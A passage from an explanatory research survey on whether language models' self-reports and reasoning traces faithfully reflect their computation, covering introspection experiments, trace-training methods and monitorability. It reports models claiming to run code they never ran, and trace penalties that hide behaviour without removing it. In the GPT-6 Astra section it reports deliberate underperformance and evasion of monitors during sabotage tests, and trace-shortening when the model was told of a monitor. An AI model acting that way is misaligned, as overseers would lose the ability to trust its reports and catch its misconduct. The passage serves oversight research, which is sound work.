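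Other results suggest that models have some information about an injection but can't identify its cause. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. Because the first message and its reply were fixed text and the vector was gone, the model couldn't infer the injection from its own words or from a continuing disturbance. It had to rely on what remained of its earlier activations.

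When asked a plain question, the model had only a 0.3% probability of answering "yes" after an injection. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The probability of a "yes" was much higher in the later-middle layers and then fell sharply in the last few, so the network contained information that the plain answer did not reflect.

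The model could also often identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. In the best condition, it recognised "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never recognised cats or bread. General noise couldn't explain this. But the model did about as well when the prompt wrongly stated that the researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made. The explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. These answers are hard to use as evidence about the model because they depend so much on the wording of the question.

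In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues gave each model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, which the model produced before it had any new text of its own to read.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
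|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. However, the researchers selected the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, so the rates would be lower for concepts chosen at random.

Zou and colleagues traced these reports to two groups of attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A group of 32 "gate heads" affects whether the model reports any change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. The researchers set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. When the researchers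 set the gate heads' outputs to their normal values, the model mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still carried the position.

This answers part of the objection, because a general signal that something is wrong wouldn't identify the affected word. The models didn't report correct positions when random vectors of the same size were injected, or when the concept was written in the text but not injected. But the models never had to choose between a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, so the study doesn't repeat the test that Singh and colleagues' models failed.

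The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and doesn't simply translate that change into words. Singh and colleagues also require the network to represent its state as its own. The gate and router heads show how a report can depend on an internal change, but they could still implement a more elaborate version of the simple rule.

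Zou and colleagues also asked why models located some concepts better than others. For the better-located concepts, the changes in the gate heads were only slightly larger, but they much more closely matched what the heads were set to read. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that preferences became reportable as they moved to earlier layers. In both cases, a state could be present in the network but unavailable to the parts that produce the report. A model may therefore be unable to report something that strongly influenced its decision.

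### Describing the activations in English

Researchers could have another system describe the model's activations instead of relying on the model's own answers. Anthropic introduced such systems, called natural language autoencoders, in 2026. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few English phrases, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases. The first copy gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

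The method can help explain how a model responds to a tool's output. In one test, the researchers rigged a tool, and the model ignored the tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. The English description indicated that the model was using an answer it already had, and circuit tracing confirmed this. A log would record the mismatch between the tool's output and the model's answer, but not the answer's source.

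Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can earn the reward without being true, as long as it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. For example, one of these systems can describe a state as the model's belief that someone is testing it, and experiments confirm that the state differs between tests and ordinary use. But the state might only record that the prompt looks artificial, and the description would identify it equally well. As with Nisbett and Wilson's distinction, knowing which state is present doesn't establish what that state causes.

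Interventions can provide some of the evidence that the description lacks. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme and steered the model by the resulting difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the state affects the choice of word. But this evidence comes from the steering, and a description from the model itself would need it just as much.

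### Which questions are worth asking?

The most useful questions to ask a model afterwards are about what it did, such as "Which files did you change?" or "Did you run the tests after the last edit?" If the harness has kept a log, anyone who can read it can check the answers without examining the neural network. Models have claimed to run code that they never ran, so their answers are mainly useful for quickly finding the right place in the log.

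Asking a model which factors mattered can also be useful, but it is better to phrase the question as a request for a prediction. Someone who asks the loan model why it rejected an applicant may get another argument about income. If they instead ask "Would you have approved the same person as a Canadian?", they can test the answer by changing one word and running the application again. If the model correctly predicts the effects of a range of such changes, and does so better than another model with the same transcript, its reports contain information about its decisions that the transcript doesn't. Atkinson and colleagues found that large models can apparently have this kind of knowledge about stable preferences. The next section discusses whether developers can train it into them more widely.

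How to treat a model's explanation of a result depends on where the computation took place. If a Python program added up the multiples of 3 and 5, the model can point to the loop, and anyone can rerun it. If the model wrote out intermediate steps, researchers can edit them to see which ones it used. But if it added 36 and 59 inside the network, its explanation of how it did so is only a hypothesis, and is likely to describe the textbook method. No model in these experiments correctly described the steps of such a hidden computation in a way that guessing couldn't explain.

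## Does training make these reports more or less truthful?

The effect depends on what developers reward. Most reinforcement learning scores only the outcome, which has had mixed effects on traces. Some methods also score the text of the trace, and this has mostly improved the property being scored, which isn't always truthfulness. A third approach trains models on explanations that researchers have verified by experiment. It has taught models to predict some of their own behaviour, though no better than an outside model can.

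### What each kind of training should do

Suppose f is 1 for rollouts that contain a certain sentence and 0 for the others. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the average push on that sentence in a group of G rollouts is roughly

(1/G) Σ_i f_i Â_i = Cov(f, r) / std(r).

The covariance, Cov(f, r), is positive if the sentence is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones. The formula doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so a sentence that helps the model reach the right answer becomes more common even if it is false. If a sentence makes no difference to the answer, its covariance is zero on average, and its frequency changes only by chance. Outcome rewards should therefore keep traces informative where the model needs written steps and have no consistent effect where it doesn't.

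*Do models say what they learn?* lists reasons to expect more truthful reports. One is that writing out the steps may help a model get the answer right, in which case training reinforces them. Another is that the model has no incentive to hide anything. The first reason applies only when the model needs the steps, and the second doesn't give the model a reason to mention a factor that influenced its answer.

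When developers add a score for the reasoning trace, training raises whatever the score measures. The trace becomes more truthful only if writing the truth is the easiest way to score well. Penalising traces that mention an unwanted behaviour can hide the behaviour without removing it, because a rollout that still contains the behaviour but doesn't mention it gets the highest score.

Training a model on verified self-explanations rewards truthful reports directly, because the model scores best when it gives the answer that an experiment confirmed. But this covers only questions that researchers can test, and the model could learn the answers from examples, as an outsider would, without any access to its own workings.

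### Outcome rewards and the use of the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of traces before and after reinforcement learning. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a more detailed version of the forced-answer test. They cut a trace of T tokens after each token k and calculate p_k, the probability that the model now gives its final answer. Then

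CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

The second property is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). The researchers delete the answer from the trace and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out twice, once with the original question and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

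Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, without tools, lowered CIR on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18 puzzles, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace hardly affected the answer. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained a second version to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On the other puzzles, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. We would expect this pattern if outcome rewards preserve useful reasoning only where the model needs it.

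The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on how the model reasoned beforehand. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 traces from a stronger model, o3-mini. Reinforcement learning then raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Without the imitation training, CIR ended at about 0.05. The same outcome reward can therefore strengthen a model's use of its written reasoning or let it decline.

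Neither measure tests whether the trace is honest. A model that has learned to solve a puzzle internally gets a low CIR even if every sentence it writes is true. The loan model's arguments about income and expenses could score well on both measures while leaving out nationality.

### Text that stays because it accompanied success

Vestigial reasoning is text that a model doesn't need, or no longer needs, but keeps writing because the text accompanied success during training. The formula above explains why it can last. Once a phrase appears in every rollout, f is always 1 and the covariance is zero, so the reward no longer makes the phrase more or less likely. A phrase might reach that point by chance, or because it helped until the network learned to do the same work internally.

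*Vestigial reasoning in RL* tests the idea on the loan model. With its usual reasoning, the model followed the nationality rule 99.5% of the time. When the researcher made it start with the recommendation, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, because the model can usually follow the rule without it, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

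That conclusion seems too strong. If guessing would be right half the time, then without the trace the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing under the original prompt, and over a third under the new one. In the earlier experiment on this model, most recommendations followed the written reasoning even after the researchers changed the applicant's nationality. The model could often manage without a trace, but it relied on the trace when there was one. To show that a trace is vestigial, researchers need to show both that the model does as well without it and that changing it doesn't change the answer.

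### Does the language of traces drift?

If the reward doesn't depend on how traces are worded, training could also make them harder to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated 14 models and found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then wrote coherent final answers. Traces from Claude models were much more legible.

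The researcher's post of the same name reports that accuracy dropped heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its trace, and that traces became less legible on harder questions, so the strange text wasn't simply vestigial. But across many responses to the same question, illegible reasoning had no real correlation with performance. The models may therefore have come to depend on writing this way without gaining anything from it.

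OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* compares this to language drift, in which wording gradually changes because nothing discourages it. The commenter doubts that the phrase is an efficient shorthand, since it repeats a word. Outcome rewards may not be the only cause, since the imitation stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains the model's wording directly.

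All this shows that some trained models write strangely, but comparing finished models can't show how fast the language changes during training. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same model's traces at regular points in training and check each time whether it still needs the odd passages.

### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing traces

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which a trace contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A model can therefore become less monitorable by omitting such information, even if it writes nothing false.

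OpenAI writes that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection. In those tests, the model could deliberately underperform without the monitor detecting it, and it sometimes got past the monitor during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The card also reports that monitorability fell in the standard tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding lower monitorability across most output lengths, so shorter traces can't fully explain the drop. According to the passage of the card in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, just telling Astra about a monitor made it shorten its trace disproportionately in one test.

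We can't tell whether outcome rewards caused the decline, because OpenAI also changed the pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning between the two models. Forkast also attributes less legible traces to recurrent depth, in which the network reuses some of its layers before it produces a token. If that is right, Astra can do more computation before each token and has less need to write its steps down. Forkast reports that Astra's score for controlling its own trace rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

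However, Astra's final messages were more truthful than Sol's, for example in OpenAI's test with the broken search tool. So a new model can report its actions more truthfully while its trace reveals less about misbehaviour.

Reading more text doesn't always help a monitor, either. Exame (2026), citing the later GPT-6.2 Astra card, reports that in a British simulation a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it read only the log of actions and 51% when it also read the full trace.

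### Rewarding the trace itself

Yu and colleagues also tried adding SR or CIR to the outcome reward:

r = r_outcome + α · SR, or r = r_outcome + β · CIR.

With α or β set to 1, rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. The obvious way for a model to cheat on SR is to repeat the question in its trace, so that the second model can answer without being shown the question separately. SR had still improved after the researchers removed such passages, which addresses most of this concern. A model can also raise CIR by getting worse at answering early, without making its reasoning any more accurate.

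Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, introduced a method called ProFIL, which aims to remove text written after the model has reached its answer. It works as follows:

1. The researchers cut traces from the original model after every step and force an answer. The first cut that gives the correct answer is the commitment point.
2. They train a probe on the original model's activations to recognise steps after that point. They then freeze both the probe and a copy of the model.
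3. During GRPO, the frozen copy processes the text of each new rollout, and the probe gives the rollout an average score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, the algorithm sets the rollout's reward and advantage to zero.

Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and one of these goes on long after the answer is settled. Plain GRPO gives both correct rollouts an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With the filter, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The concise correct rollout now gets an advantage of +1.73, the padded one gets 0, and the wrong ones get −0.58 if they pass the filter. The method therefore stops reinforcing padding without penalizing it, and gives more weight to correct rollouts that end sooner.

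The table compares ProFIL with ordinary GRPO. Padding is the percentage of traces that the probe flags, except on ToolUse, where it is the average percentage of a trace's planning blocks that the probe flags.

| Test | Padding, GRPO | Padding, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
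| ToolUse | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |

Parekh and Goyal summarise this as a reduction of 11% to 100%, but the 100% is a fall from three traces in 500 to none. The clearest result is on the programming test LiveCodeBench, where ProFIL's final accuracy was slightly lower, though its best accuracy during training was higher, at 37% against 30%. Penalising length instead made traces shorter on this test but raised padding to 37.4%.

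The main risk is that the model learns to lower its probe score without making its reports more truthful. Freezing the copy removes one way to do this, because the trained model can't lower the score by changing its own activations and has to write different text instead. But it could still find untruthful wording that the probe doesn't detect.

To check for this, Parekh and Goyal had GPT-4.1 judge 100 LiveCodeBench traces from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% as faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL, which suggests a real change. They also made new forced-answer labels during and after training, and the probe perfectly separated padded traces from the others. Its AUROC on the original held-out traces was only 0.928, so the new examples may have been easier.

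A judge that compared pairs of traces found the ordinary model's more padded in 71% of GSM8K pairs but only 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs, even though the probe had found almost nothing to remove on GSM8K. The judge and the probe seem to measure somewhat different things. Parekh and Goyal also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

ProFIL can make a trace a better guide to when the model reached its answer. It doesn't check the text before that point, so a trace that contains false reasons could still pass the filter if it ends soon after the model reaches its answer.

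### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on questions about their own behaviour that an experiment can settle. In one example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 explanations. The parameter names had misled it, since it made the mistake in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b.

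Their system, CHIVE, finds such cases automatically. It collects many responses to the same prompt, and an investigator model picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each edit gives a yes-or-no question about whether it would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points "yes" and those that changed it by at most 15 points "no". They dropped the edits in between, where the answer was less clear.

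They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 of these questions, with Claude Opus as the investigator. They also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 questions from its own investigations, to rule out the possibility that the model was just learning from a stronger one. Each question came after the model's own response in the same conversation.

The researchers then used two hint tests that were not used in training. In one, a user gave an opinion on who was wrong in a personal dispute. In the other, an MMLU question came with a suggested answer. In both tests, the model had gone along with the hint and had to say whether it would have answered differently without it. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows approximate accuracy in percent, calculated from the rates of correct and false "yes" answers. It also includes results for Claude Opus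 4.8 reading the same transcripts, for comparison.

| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50.0 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU answer | 50.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | MMLU answer | 59.0 | 72.0 | 79.5 |

The training helped in all four cases, although Opus was still more accurate in three. The improvement is notable because earlier training of this kind had mostly transferred from one type of hint to another. Before training, the smaller model almost always answered "yes" and the larger one almost always answered "no", so part of the gain came from correcting these biases.

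Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether each model had learned to use information that only it has. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's. Each model predicted its own behaviour about as well as the other model did. The training therefore produced accurate predictions without any sign of self-knowledge. Another team found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves in a hint test, and Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference.

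*Introspective Coupling* (2026) finds that when a model's behaviour changes during training but the training labels stay fixed, its explanations can follow the new behaviour instead of the old labels. For example, a model might at first answer A with a hint and B without it, so the label is that removing the hint changes the answer. If the model answers B in both cases after training, that label is out of date, but the model may still correctly explain that removing the hint changes nothing. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier self wouldn't do this, so the result is some evidence that the explanations depend on the model's current behaviour. But it doesn't show that the model observes the process behind that behaviour.

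### Open questions and why they are harder

A user is more likely to ask "Why did you do that?" than to propose an edit. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to answer this question with a full explanation, but the results were much weaker. Judges checked whether the explanations cited the hint when it had made a difference and left it out when it hadn't. The larger model's accuracy on this test rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model's didn't improve. When the hint was the user's opinion, the smaller model cited it in 84% of cases where it had made the difference and 82% of cases where it hadn't. The training had taught the smaller model to give a type of explanation that is often right, but not to recognize when it applies.

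The researchers also gave the trained models' explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. Weak models predicted better with the explanations than with the transcript alone, but strong models predicted worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Explanations are harder to grade and train than yes-or-no answers, which an experiment can check against a single label, because an explanation may name one cause correctly, miss another and include a third that played no part.

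Another case that CHIVE found shows why better explanations are needed. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its trace mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses. Like the shoppers who chose the last pair of stockings, the model gave a sensible reason for its choice but didn't mention the show's place in the list.

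### Long tasks with tools

None of these studies shows that training makes reports more truthful in long tasks with tools. Yu and colleagues' models had no tools, and Parekh and Goyal's ToolUse test has 68 traces, each limited to 4,096 tokens. In that test, the number of traces with no flagged planning block rose from two to ten, and the number ending in the right call rose by two.

About 9% of Karvonen and colleagues' prompts came from collections with system instructions or tool use, but their models wrote at most 500 tokens per response and didn't use reasoning traces in the main experiments. Their trained models also improved on simulated conversations with tools, although those prompts were at most 4,096 tokens long.

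Extending the method to agents that work for hours would take a lot of compute. Each label requires 10 or more new responses for every edit, and each response would require restoring the environment to the same state and repeating much of the task. Small differences early on could also lead to completely different work later, which would hide the effect of the edit.

Training models to report their actions truthfully should be much easier than training them to report their reasons truthfully, because the harness log already records what they did and can supply the labels. For questions about why the model made a particular change, developers could start with single decisions, rerunning the agent from a saved point and stopping it at its next tool call.
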